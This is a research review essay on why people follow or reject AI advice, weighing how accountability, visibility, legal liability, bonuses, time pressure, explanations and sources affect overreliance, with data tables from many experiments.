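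What people have to answer for may also matter. In a 1999 review of general research on accountability, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that people think most carefully when they expect to explain how they reached a decision, rather than just its result, to someone whose view they don't know. The payment formula suggests another reason to ask about the process when people use AI. If the AI is right 99.9% of the time, someone who answers only for bad outcomes will rarely have to answer for anything. But a reviewer can ask how someone checked a recommendation even when it was right, so the reason to check doesn't fade as the AI improves. The accountability experiments above did not test this prediction.

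Accountability can also lead people to choose whatever is easiest to defend. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla point out in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that people who must answer to a third party often try harder and decide better, but may decide worse if they try to anticipate what that party would prefer. Managers have a reason to follow an algorithm if they expect an auditor to trust it, or to override it if they expect a supervisor to value independent judgement, whether or not the algorithm is right.

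### The fear of looking dependent on AI

Almog (2025, *Barriers to AI Adoption*) tested whether people follow an AI less when others can see them following it. He hired 450 American freelancers through Upwork, an online labour market, for a half-hour job sorting images. They gave an answer, saw an AI's recommendation and could then change their answer. The job paid $10, and 30% of the workers would be invited back to do it again for $20, partly on the advice of a human resources (HR) specialist.

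The specialist saw how many of each worker's final answers were correct and, for some workers, also how often they had changed their answer after seeing the AI's recommendation. The workers knew what the specialist would see. They also knew the specialist had been told to judge them only by how accurate they were likely to be on the same task with the same AI, so they had no official reason to hide their use of it.

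Workers switched to the AI's recommendation in 30.5% of cases when their switching was private and 26.2% when it was visible, and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. They spent about two seconds longer on their first answers when switching was visible, but those answers were no more accurate, and they did not get better at choosing when to switch. For every ten switches they gave up, they lost about six correct answers. Visibility therefore produced underreliance, even though the workers' chance of better-paid work depended on accuracy.

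A third group of workers also learned that the specialist knew about their strong record on the platform. The effect remained, so the workers seem to have worried about more than a stranger taking them for beginners. To find out what else worried them, Almog let workers choose whether their public feedback would highlight their effort, skill or confidence in their own judgement. When the feedback would also show how much they had used the AI, the share who chose confidence more than doubled.

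Their fear may have been justified. Almog later had returning workers rate one another and paid them based on their eventual partner's accuracy. They still rated people lower for using the AI. Switching to its recommendations three more times hurt a worker's rating slightly more than one wrong answer did.

The effect also occurred when being seen to use AI had no consequences for people's pay or reputation. In a companion experiment, *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), Almog gave online participants 50 rounds of a similar task and made their use of AI visible. They too followed the AI less, which reduced their own chances of earning a bonus.

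The field experiment is some of the best evidence for the organisational account because the AI, the task and the pay were the same in each group. A lack of thought or a wish to save effort does not easily explain the drop in switching, since people spent more time on their first answers. Visibility also gave them no new information about the AI's accuracy.

### Whether courts punish doctors for following an AI or for overriding it

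A doctor who disagrees with an AI has to consider how a court would judge the decision if the patient were harmed. In 2019 the legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen warned that the law could discourage doctors from following good AI advice. Courts compare doctors with the accepted standard of care, so a doctor who follows an AI's unusual recommendation takes a legal risk.

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) turned one of these scholars' examples into an experiment with 2,000 American adults. Participants read about a patient with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted an AI about the dose of a drug. The AI recommended either the standard dose or one five times as high, and the doctor accepted or rejected its advice. The patient came to harm in every version. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable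 doctor could have made the same decision.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with American adults, German adults and German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts whom they appoint themselves, whereas American juries decide between experts hired by each side. The table below arranges the average ratings by the dose the doctor gave:

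| | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Unusual dose, AI agreed | Unusual dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| American adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

For the same dose, every group rated the doctor as more reasonable when the AI had agreed, although some of the German differences are small enough to be due to chance. Among Americans, the AI's agreement raised the rating by about 1.2 points in 2020 and 0.4 points in 2023, for either dose. Tacconelli and colleagues describe the 2023 result as a successful replication. The pattern held, but the effect was about a third as large.

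A doctor who receives standard advice is therefore safest following it, because rejecting it means departing from both the AI and normal practice. When the AI recommends something unusual, the doctor must depart from one or the other, and participants rated accepting and rejecting the advice about equally. The law may thus discourage doctors from following unusual AI advice much less than Price and his colleagues feared.

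The risk of being sued over a missed diagnosis gives doctors a stronger reason to agree with an AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study led by Michael Bernstein in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in cases against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. In one case, the radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the case didn't mention AI, compared with about half when an AI had also missed the bleeding and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it.

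The radiologist made the same mistake each time, so only the AI's finding could have made the mistake look worse to jurors. This gives radiologists a reason to report anything an AI flags, even if they think it is a false alarm. They also have a reason to accept an AI's all-clear, since a mistake looks more forgivable when the AI made it too. The experiment didn't test how jurors would judge a radiologist who followed a false alarm and harmed a patient through unnecessary treatment. The risk of blame in such cases could make radiologists less willing to report what the AI flags.

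Jurors' views also depend on what they know about the AI and how the radiologist used it. When the AI had also missed the bleeding, telling participants how often its all-clear results were wrong reduced the share who sided with the patient from half to a third. Some of the same researchers later tested a case where the AI had found the bleeding and the radiologist had read the scan either once or twice. According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), participants sided with the patient less often after a double read. The outcome was equally bad either way, so they seem to have given the radiologist credit for a more careful procedure.

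In all these cases, the patient has already been harmed. A doctor deciding what to do must also consider how likely harm is, and Tobia and colleagues note that a strong enough reason to think the AI is wrong should outweigh the legal protection of following it. Real jurors also hear from expert witnesses, and most malpractice claims settle before trial, although the verdict each side expects influences the settlement. Most importantly, the experiments measured how people judge doctors, not how often doctors follow AI. The radiologists Agarwal and colleagues studied gave the AI's predictions little weight, but they were reading old scans and faced no risk of being sued.

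Doctors may also worry about their colleagues' opinions, which can push them to rely on AI less. Almog cites a 2025 study by Yang and colleagues in which physicians thought less of the clinical skills of peers who relied on generative AI. A radiologist who agrees with an AI too often could therefore lose colleagues' respect, even though disagreeing with it just once could lead to a lost lawsuit. Colleagues may notice how someone uses AI every day, while a jury would see only the rare case that went wrong. Which pressure is stronger may therefore depend on which decisions the hospital records and who can see them.

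## Whether bonuses and time pressure change how often people follow wrong advice

If people don't check AI advice because checking isn't worth the effort, a bigger bonus should make them check more and a tighter deadline should make them check less. If seeing the AI's answer stops them from thinking, they aren't weighing whether to check, so money and time should make little difference. Varying bonuses and deadlines therefore looks like a good way to decide between the two explanations.

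Few researchers hold the second view so strictly. Shaw and Nave expected bonuses to reduce cognitive surrender and time limits to increase it, and someone who believes that people save effort would predict the same. So besides knowing whether money or time has an effect, we need to know whether people respond to the amount at stake or just to the reminder, and what else the researchers changed along with the money.

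### A bonus combined with feedback

For their third experiment, Shaw and Nave recruited 450 people online and gave them the same kind of puzzles and rigged chatbot as before. One group of 238 people earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. The other 212 got neither the money nor the feedback. One puzzle came without the chatbot, to measure how well people did alone.

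| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice, if consulted | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Followed wrong advice, if consulted | 80.0% | 57.7% |
| Correct when the chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Correct when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Correct without a chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |

People with the bonus and feedback rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others. They also followed right advice a little more often, so they hadn't just become more suspicious of everything the chatbot said. Their discernment, the gap between how often they followed right advice and wrong advice, was about 35 percentage points, compared with about 8 for the others. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people can't think once an AI has answered.

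People given the bonus and feedback still followed wrong advice more often than not. Their accuracy was about 36 points higher when the chatbot was right than when it was wrong, compared with a gap of about 38 points for people without the bonus and feedback. In an article from Wharton Executive Education (2026), Nave describes a good AI system as one that helps people when it is right and doesn't harm them when it is wrong. The chatbot failed this standard in both groups. Compared with having no chatbot, wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 12 points without the bonus and feedback and about 19 points with them.

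The harm grew because the bonus and feedback helped people most when they worked alone. This also complicates the main result, because the chatbot's wrong answers were the tempting ones, so people who solve more puzzles will match its errors less often, whatever they think of it. Unaided errors fell by 21.8 points, and people followed wrong advice 22.3 points less often. The comparison is rough, because each person solved only one puzzle alone and some hardly used the chatbot, but it suggests that people may have become better at the puzzles rather than more critical of the AI.

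Shaw and Nave also introduced the money and the feedback together, so their results can't show which of the two mattered. Feedback alone could have had a large effect. Suppose a participant starts out believing that the chatbot is right 90% of the time, and can correct half of its errors by checking. With 20 cents at stake, a check is worth 0.1 × 0.5 × 20 = 1 cent. After a few puzzles, the participant learns from the feedback that the chatbot is right only about half the time. A check is now worth 5 cents, although the bonus and the effort of checking haven't changed. Feedback may also teach people that the obvious answer to this kind of puzzle is usually wrong.

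### When people can say "I don't know"

Marcoccia and colleagues tested the effect of money without also giving feedback on each answer. In five experiments with a total of 3,132 people, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that the language model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. Participants could decline to answer, which most experiments on overreliance don't allow.

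Participants' answers did not affect their pay in the first two experiments. People without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions in one and 44% in the other, while people who could ask the AI declined 6% and 3%. In the other three experiments, half the participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In Studies 3 and 4, the researchers reminded them of this at every question. Study 4 also displayed the AI's answer beside each question automatically, much as search engines now do, instead of letting participants choose whether to ask.

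| | "I don't know" | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 3: no AI, no stakes | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| Study 3: no AI, stakes | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| Study 3: AI on request, no stakes | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| Study 3: AI on request, stakes | 8% | 16% | 76% |
| Study 4: no AI, no stakes | 35% | 27% | 38% |
| Study 4: no AI, stakes | 39% | 27% | 34% |
| Study 4: AI always shown, no stakes | 1% | 7% | 92% |
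| Study 4: AI always shown, stakes | 7% | 14% | 79% |

The last column is the remainder after the first two. In Study 3, access to the AI reduced "I don't know" answers from 32% to 2% without stakes and from 41% to 8% with stakes. Under the payment rule, the average participant with stakes would lose about 3 cents over the six questions without the AI and about 36 cents with it.

Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that stakes would make people say "I don't know" more often, but that the AI would weaken this effect. They found no evidence that it did. In Study 3, stakes raised "I don't know" responses by 9 points without the AI and by 6 points with it, a difference that chance could easily explain. Even with stakes, people who had the AI said "I don't know" far less often than people who didn't.

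The researchers argue that this can't be sensible delegation because the advice was nearly always wrong, but the participants didn't know that. When the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest one but were often right on the others, so anyone used to such chatbots had reason to expect a good answer. A person who thinks an AI is right 80% of the time expects to gain 6 cents on average by giving its answer, and nothing by declining. People may therefore have stopped saying "I don't know" because they overrated this AI rather than because they were no longer thinking.

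In Study 3, people asked for advice less often when money was at stake, on an average of 4.53 of the six questions compared with 5.27 without stakes. Asking was free and took almost no effort, so someone who trusted the AI should have asked at least as often with money at stake. The drop suggests that the money made some people wonder whether the AI knew the answer.

In Study 4, participants with the AI saw its answer without asking, so stakes could affect only how they used it. Stakes doubled the share of right answers and cut the share of wrong ones from 92% to 79%. Participants may have looked up some answers elsewhere, which the researchers didn't record. But people without the AI could have done that too, and stakes did not make them more accurate in Studies 3 and 4. It seems more likely that some participants half-remembered the film and trusted their memory over the AI only when money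 was at stake. The stakes were only ten cents, and larger ones might have had a larger effect.

### Higher stakes on a task people do badly

Larger stakes don't always help, though. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) asked 302 people to judge whether 24 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants judged each review, saw an AI's verdict and then answered again. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them, and after two practice reviews they gave no feedback. A right answer normally earned 50 cents. On a third of the reviews, people also lost 80 cents for each wrong answer, which raised the difference in pay between a right and a wrong answer from 50 cents to $1.30.

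People did not resist wrong advice any better when they had more to lose. The share of correct first answers that people kept after the AI contradicted them fell by 6% among those who saw only the AI's verdict, and by 8% among those who also read an explanation written by ChatGPT. These drops are small, but Haduong and Smith had predicted an increase.

The rule for when checking is worthwhile can explain this. People tell genuine reviews from fake ones only about 55% of the time, barely better than chance, so rereading a review will catch few of the AI's errors, and checking has little value even when the stakes are high. Someone who is unsure and has more to lose may even rely more on a second opinion. In the maze study, where errors were easy to prove, a bigger bonus did reduce overreliance. A bonus seems to help mainly when people can recognise an error once they look for it.

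### Puzzles against the clock

Both accounts predict that people in a hurry will follow more wrong advice, so time pressure is less useful than bonuses for testing which account is right. It can still show whether people gain anything by accepting these errors.

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, had people prescribe medicines to imaginary sick aliens. Each puzzle gave the alien's symptoms and a set of rules, from which people could deduce the best medicine. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a wrong one 20% of the time, and a second-best one that also worked the other 20%. Some participants saw the recommendation together with the puzzle (AI-first), while others saw it only after giving their own answer (human-first). Under time pressure, a 60-second clock counted down on each puzzle and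 turned red at zero, but people could still answer after that.

In the first experiment, 159 people worked through four five-minute blocks, alternating between blocks with and without time pressure. AI-first participants accepted 51% of the wrong or second-best recommendations without time pressure and 56% with it, a difference that chance could explain. But Swaroop and colleagues noticed that people who had worked under time pressure kept working fast after it was removed, so the blocks without it were not a fair comparison. In the second experiment, 316 new participants therefore worked for 20 minutes either with time pressure throughout or without any.

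| | Overreliance | Seconds per puzzle | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-first, no clock | 41% | 76 | 0.77 |
| AI-first, clock | 59% | 41 | 0.74 |
| Human-first, no clock | 36% | 79 | 0.79 |
| Human-first, clock | 44% | 55 | 0.76 |
| No AI, no clock | – | 86 | 0.66 |
| No AI, clock | – | 44 | 0.51 |

Choosing the best medicine scored 1, and choosing the second-best scored 0.5. When people saw the AI's advice before making their own choice, time pressure raised overreliance by 18 points, far more than would be expected by chance. When they chose first and then saw the advice, the increase was smaller and less certain.

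The AI-first participants lost very little by this. Their average score fell from 0.77 to 0.74, but they worked nearly twice as fast. At those speeds, someone would finish about 16 puzzles in 20 minutes without time pressure and score about 12 points, or finish 29 with it and score about 22. Half of the "wrong" advice also named a medicine that worked, so people who accepted it lost only half a point. Since the task was to treat as many aliens as possible, relying on the AI was a good strategy, and one we would expect from people who weigh effort against results.

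It is less clear why people in the first experiment kept up their pace after the time pressure ended. They may have formed a habit, which would fit badly with the idea that people weigh each case afresh. Or they may have learned under time pressure that they could work fast, and continued because it still let them treat more aliens.

### A thirty-second limit

Shaw and Nave also tested time pressure in their second experiment and found no rise in how often people followed wrong advice. Of 485 people, 228 had 30 seconds for each puzzle and 257 had as long as they liked.

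| | No limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Consulted the chatbot | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| Followed right advice, if consulted | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Followed wrong advice, if consulted | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Correct without a chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |

The 30-second limit made people much worse at solving puzzles alone, but they followed wrong advice about as often as before. They also didn't use the chatbot more often, perhaps because typing a question and reading the reply takes up much of that time.

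Time pressure may have made people follow wrong advice more often, even though these figures don't show it. Shaw and Nave scored a puzzle as wrong if time ran out, so unanswered puzzles counted as cases where people didn't follow the chatbot. Under time pressure, people followed right advice less often, by 13 points. Being in a hurry gives people little reason to reject right answers, so unanswered puzzles probably explain much of that fall. If they explain all of it, and were equally common after wrong advice, then people who answered in time followed wrong advice about 86% of the time.

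In Shaw and Nave's pooled analysis of their experiments, people under a time limit rejected wrong advice nearly as often as people without one, but they seldom went on to solve the puzzle. The share of cases in which people rejected the advice and solved the puzzle fell from about 18% to 6.2% under the time limit, while the share in which they rejected it but failed to solve the puzzle rose from about 6% to 13.8%. Some commentary reports only the first change, which gives the impression that the time limit had a clear effect on how often people followed wrong advice. For example, the news article *Research finds AI users scarily willing to surrender their cognition to LLMs* (2026) accurately reports a drop of 12 percentage points in people's tendency to correct the faulty AI, but this figure counts only cases in which people also solved the puzzle.

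The pooled analysis also implies, by subtraction, that people under the time limit followed wrong advice in 80% of cases, not 72.3%. Different treatment of blanks might explain the gap between these two counts of the same group, but the gap is larger than the effect the experiment was designed to detect.

When the chatbot was right, using it reduced the accuracy people lost under the time limit. Among participants who used it on at most one puzzle, accuracy fell from 51.5% to 34.0%. Among those who used it at least twice, accuracy fell from 80.0% to 71.3% on puzzles where the chatbot was right, and from 20.4% to 12.1% on puzzles where it was wrong.

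### Which step is rushed

The effect of a deadline also depends on which stage of the decision it limits. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, varied how long people could look at a case at the start and how long they had for their final decision. The effect of the initial time depended on the task, but people were more likely to follow the AI when they had longer for the final decision.

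This result and the seemingly opposite one with the aliens are compatible if hurried people keep whichever answer they already have. When the AI's advice comes first, that is probably the AI's answer. People who have already committed to their own answer would keep it, and miss good advice as well as bad. This would also explain why time pressure raised overreliance less among the human-first participants. They were timed on both steps, so rushing their first answer may have made them more willing to switch, while rushing their second look made them less willing.

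In Haduong and Smith's study, too, the deadline covered both steps. On some reviews, people earned the bonus only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds. They took about 20 seconds on these reviews, compared with 30 on the others. Under the deadline, those who read ChatGPT's explanations abandoned more of their correct first answers and accepted less of the AI's correct advice. The time pressure mainly made them worse at judging when to follow the AI, rather than more or less inclined to follow it.

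### Professionals and real workloads

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested time pressure on 28 people who work in pathology, most of them with over 15 years' experience. The participants estimated what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images were tumour cells. Two weeks later they repeated the task with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had only ten seconds per image for half of the images.

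The researchers counted how often people's estimates moved from the correct side of a 25% threshold to the wrong side after wrong advice. This happened in 19 of 280 cases (about 7%) with the countdown and in the same number without it. The 7% is a share of all estimates, including those where the AI was right, so it isn't comparable with the overreliance rates above. After these reversals, the final estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it. With only 19 reversals in each group, that difference is suggestive at best.

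Rosbach and colleagues also measured how far people moved towards the AI's estimate, on a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it). The average rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it. Part of this rise may be an artefact, because the researchers measured each movement from an estimate the same person had made two weeks earlier, and estimates made in ten seconds are less consistent. That inconsistency makes people seem to have moved more, even if the AI had no influence on them. The study had no group that did the task twice without AI, which would have shown how much people's estimates vary anyway.

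Countdowns also don't reproduce the time pressure of a busy hospital well. As Rosbach and colleagues point out, pathologists usually feel pressed because many cases are waiting, not because each one has a time limit. A pathologist with a backlog can spend five seconds on an easy slide and save the time for a difficult one, but a ten-second limit on every slide leaves almost no room to do this. Experiments with countdowns may therefore exaggerate the harm that a heavy workload does to people who can tell which cases are difficult and divide their effort accordingly.

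*Offloading Score* (2026) uses a more realistic deadline. Its participants had either one hour or four to build web applications with any AI tools they liked, with 20 people in each group. The study was designed to validate a new measure of reliance, not to test the effect of deadlines. It treats as well established that time pressure makes people rely more on tools, and counts a higher score in the one-hour group as evidence that the measure works. But the studies it cites for this include those by Swaroop and colleagues and by Haduong and Smith, whose results are more mixed. Rosbach and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which people relied on automation less when time was short. Without direct measurements from workplaces, it remains uncertain how a full day's caseload changes reliance.

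### Long series and rare errors

After judging forty short biographies in a typical experiment, a person may be too bored to read the next one. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, tested this with 47 people, who matched each of 50 biographies to one of five occupations. A simple AI model suggested an answer for each biography and was wrong exactly once in every five. In half of the conditions, people did all the biographies in a single session. In the other half, they did five at a time, with at least an hour between sessions.

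Overreliance rose by about 1.5 percentage points with each block of five cases, or about 13 points from the first block to the last. People also spent less and less time on each case. Both trends are what one would expect if people were becoming complacent. But splitting the series into short sessions didn't clearly help. Overreliance rose in the short sessions too when people saw explanations of the AI's suggestions, and fell slightly when they didn't. On average it was, if anything, higher in the short sessions.

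With about a dozen people in each of the four groups, and one wrong suggestion per block, a single person could change a group's rate by around 8 percentage points. The short sessions also didn't provide much rest, since participants complained about how many there were. Zhang and colleagues suggest another explanation for the rise: people come to trust an AI as they use it, however the work is spread out. People have some reason to trust an AI that is right four times in five.

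Swaroop and colleagues gave one group AI-first advice on a random third of the puzzles, and either human-first advice or none on the rest. Without time pressure, this group accepted wrong AI-first advice more often than people who received it on every puzzle. This fits poorly with the idea that constant exposure to advice makes people careless. Perhaps the group valued the advice more because they didn't always have it. The difference disappeared under time pressure.

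Errors were common in all of these experiments, partly because researchers need enough of them to study. The AI gave wrong or second-best advice 40% of the time in the alien puzzles. It was wrong half the time in the logic puzzles and hotel reviews, and almost always in the film questions.

Older research suggests that people are more likely to miss things that are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search for particular objects in cluttered images similar to X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman and colleagues studied people who supervised an automated system while doing other tasks. These people caught far fewer of the system's failures when its reliability was constant than when it kept changing. When supervising the system was their only task, they caught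 nearly all of the failures, so boredom alone did not explain the misses.

Missing rare errors doesn't prove that people have stopped paying attention. Checking is less useful when the AI rarely errs, so a person with other work to do might reasonably stop checking. To find out whether people chose to stop or just lost focus, researchers would have to change how worthwhile checking is and see whether people check more or less.

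### An experiment that could settle the dispute

A decisive experiment would have to vary the value of checking the AI's advice separately from the reminder that checking matters. The maze bonuses did not separate the two, but an experiment could, because the value of checking depends on both the bonus and how often the AI errs.

Suppose that participants can open a source that always shows whether the AI is right, and that the researchers tell them truthfully how often it errs:

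| AI's error rate | Bonus for a right answer | Value of opening the source |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40 cents | 2 cents |
| 20% | 10 cents | 2 cents |
| 20% | 40 cents | 8 cents |

People who weigh the likely bonus against the time checking takes should open the source about equally often in the first two conditions and more often in the third. They should also open it less often if it takes 30 seconds to load instead of five. People who respond only to the size of the bonus should open it more often for 40 cents than for 10, whatever the error rate. Another group would get no bonus but would see a warning before each case that the AI might be wrong. If the warning raised checking as much as 40 cents did, the best explanation would be that people hadn't thought of checking.

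The researchers should count how often people open the source as well as how often they accept wrong advice. This would avoid the problem in Shaw and Nave's third experiment, where people may have rejected more wrong answers because they had become better at the puzzles. Adding a group that isn't told the AI's error rate would show how much overreliance comes from misjudging the AI.

Finally, the series should include several hundred cases, with an announcement partway through that the AI's error rate has risen from 5% to 20%. People who had stopped checking because it wasn't worthwhile should then start again. If they kept accepting the AI's answers without checking, even with 40 cents at stake and a source that opens in five seconds, it would be much harder to argue that they were choosing not to check.

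## Whether explanations, confidence figures and sources help people catch errors

A designer can try to make an AI's answers easier to check instead of paying people to check them. Designers usually do this by showing the AI's reasons, confidence or sources, or by warning people that it makes mistakes. They hope that a bad reason will expose a bad answer. For example, if an AI rates a car as overpriced because of its high mileage, but the listing shows 20,000 km, the buyer knows to ignore the rating. But giving any reason might make an answer look sound, leading people to accept wrong advice they would otherwise have doubted.

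Whether explanations help people catch errors depends largely on whether the reasons given for wrong answers look worse than those given for right ones. If they look equally good, people can't use them to tell right advice from wrong. A display that lowers acceptance of right and wrong advice equally doesn't help people tell them apart either.

### Highlighted words and features

Many explanations highlight the parts of the input that most influenced the AI's answer. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested such explanations on online workers who judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or negative. Other workers answered law-school admission questions, with short written arguments as explanations. About 100 people took part in each version of each task. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the law questions, close to people's accuracy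 without it. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and confidence, and some also saw an explanation.

The explanations made no measurable difference to overall accuracy. On beer reviews, people scored 88% with highlighted words and 89% with the confidence figure alone. But explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong, so they were more accurate when it was right and, on beer reviews and law questions, less accurate when it was wrong.

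The study's design partly explains this on the law questions. The researchers took their arguments for the right answers from a preparation book. The book had none for the wrong answers, so they wrote those themselves, matching the tone and length. This gave participants little chance of spotting a wrong answer by its weak argument.

Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about one, explanations raised people's accuracy by about five percentage points. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the AI's mistakes on these reviews and, because they learned the right answer after each one, soon relied on the AI less.

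The researchers also tried highlighting the evidence for both verdicts when the AI was unsure. People then followed its uncertain advice less often, but their overall accuracy did not improve. A person who doubts the AI still has to find the right answer. Few people seem to have used the highlights to look for mistakes. In a sample of participants' comments that the researchers classified, 29 people said they used the explanations to skim the text, and 17 said they used them to check the AI's reasoning.

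Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, investigated why explanations can backfire. They had 200 people judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. About half also saw how much each feature of the car had contributed to the AI's answer. The AI was normally right 98% of the time, but the researchers tampered with its data so that it was wrong on half the cars. On average, people gave up one right answer because of the AI and corrected only 0.6 wrong ones.

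Afterwards, participants rated how clear the AI's reasoning was, how competent it was and how responsible it was for the outcome. Matschak and colleagues found that perceived clarity had two competing effects on how often people gave up right answers. For each standard deviation of perceived clarity:

- the direct effect was a fall of 0.255 standard deviations;
- the indirect effect was a rise of 0.428, because people who found the AI clear also trusted it more and held it more responsible;
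- the total effect was a rise of 0.173.

People who found the AI clearer also switched to right answers more often, by almost the same amount (0.174), so they followed the AI more but were no better at telling its right advice from its wrong advice.

This is weaker evidence against explanations than it seems, because the researchers randomized who saw explanations but not who found the AI clear. Explanations raised perceived clarity by only 0.192 standard deviations. Multiplying that by the total effect gives a negligible rise of about 0.03. The paper's correlations imply that people with explanations abandoned about 0.3 more right answers on average over the 12 cars, a difference that chance could explain. People may also have rated the AI as clear and competent because they had just followed it.

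### Reasons written by a language model

A language model can write a paragraph supporting almost any answer, and the paragraph may not describe how the model reached that answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested how such paragraphs affect people's judgement. Each of the 308 participants answered eight two-option questions with help from a fictional chatbot called Theta, which got four of them right. Theta's answers came with a written explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither. The researchers generated the explanations by asking ChatGPT why each answer was correct, even when the answer was wrong.

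| What came with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

The first difference is negative because Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of pilot study participants had answered correctly, so the wrong answers seemed more plausible than the right ones. The best way to read the table is to compare its rows.

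Explanations raised people's acceptance of both right and wrong answers, with no clear sign that they helped people tell the two apart. Without sources, explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 11 points and of wrong answers by under five, though the smaller rise could be due to chance. With sources, they raised acceptance of right answers by 6.5 points and of wrong answers by nearly nine.

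This may be because participants thought Theta's explanations justified wrong answers about as well as right ones, rating them 5.51 and 5.52 on average on a seven-point scale. The explanations also made people less curious. They wanted to ask a follow-up question about 65% of the wrong answers that came without an explanation or sources, but only 28% of those that came with an explanation.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers were self-contradictory. For example, when asked whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, Theta said yes, but then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with self-contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones.

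This looks like better discernment, since only explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. But the contradictions arose by accident in three questions, and people may have found the wrong answers to those questions less convincing anyway. Many people also missed or ignored the contradictions. They accepted wrong answers with contradictory explanations only a few percentage points less often than wrong answers with no explanation, which were accepted about 73% of the time.

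### Links and documents

In the same experiment, sources helped people more than explanations did. When answers came without an explanation, adding links raised acceptance of right answers by about six points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by ten. People got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and chance is unlikely to explain the improvement. The links led to real pages that were mostly accurate, so they tended to support Theta when it was right and contradict it when it was wrong.

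Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a link, and people clicked in about a quarter of the cases where they could. Those who clicked were right 60.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% for those who didn't, but they spent about a minute longer on the question. Participants earned a flat fee, with nothing extra for right answers, that worked out at $14.70 an hour, or about 25 cents a minute. At that rate, and assuming clicking caused the whole 11-point gain, the extra minute was worthwhile only if a right answer was worth about $2.30 more than a wrong one.

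Even people who opened a source accepted Theta's answer 63% of the time when it was wrong. They may have skimmed the page, missed the relevant sentence or believed Theta over the source.

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) made sources easier to reach by putting them in the same window as the AI's answer. Each of the 208 participants saw eight claims from fact-checking websites, such as that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, an AI gave a verdict of true or false and a certainty figure, and participants could click to open two documents. They then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the AI was certain or uncertain, and the third saw neither.

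In this study, 64% of people opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. Warren and colleagues note that only 10% to 28% of people clicked in earlier studies with external links. Convenience may not be the only reason for the higher figure. In early trials, participants had concentrated on the documents and largely ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question from whether the claim was true to whether to use the AI's verdict. People who have to decide whether an AI needs to do more research may naturally look at its sources.

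| | No explanation | Explanation of verdict | Explanation of certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when right | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Used the verdict when wrong | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| Opened every document | 83% | 57% | 55% |

People in all three groups were good at telling right verdicts from wrong ones, using the right ones 37 to 39 percentage points more often. Neither kind of explanation measurably changed this. Explanations replaced some of the reading, apparently without making decisions worse, so they may save time even if they don't help people catch errors.

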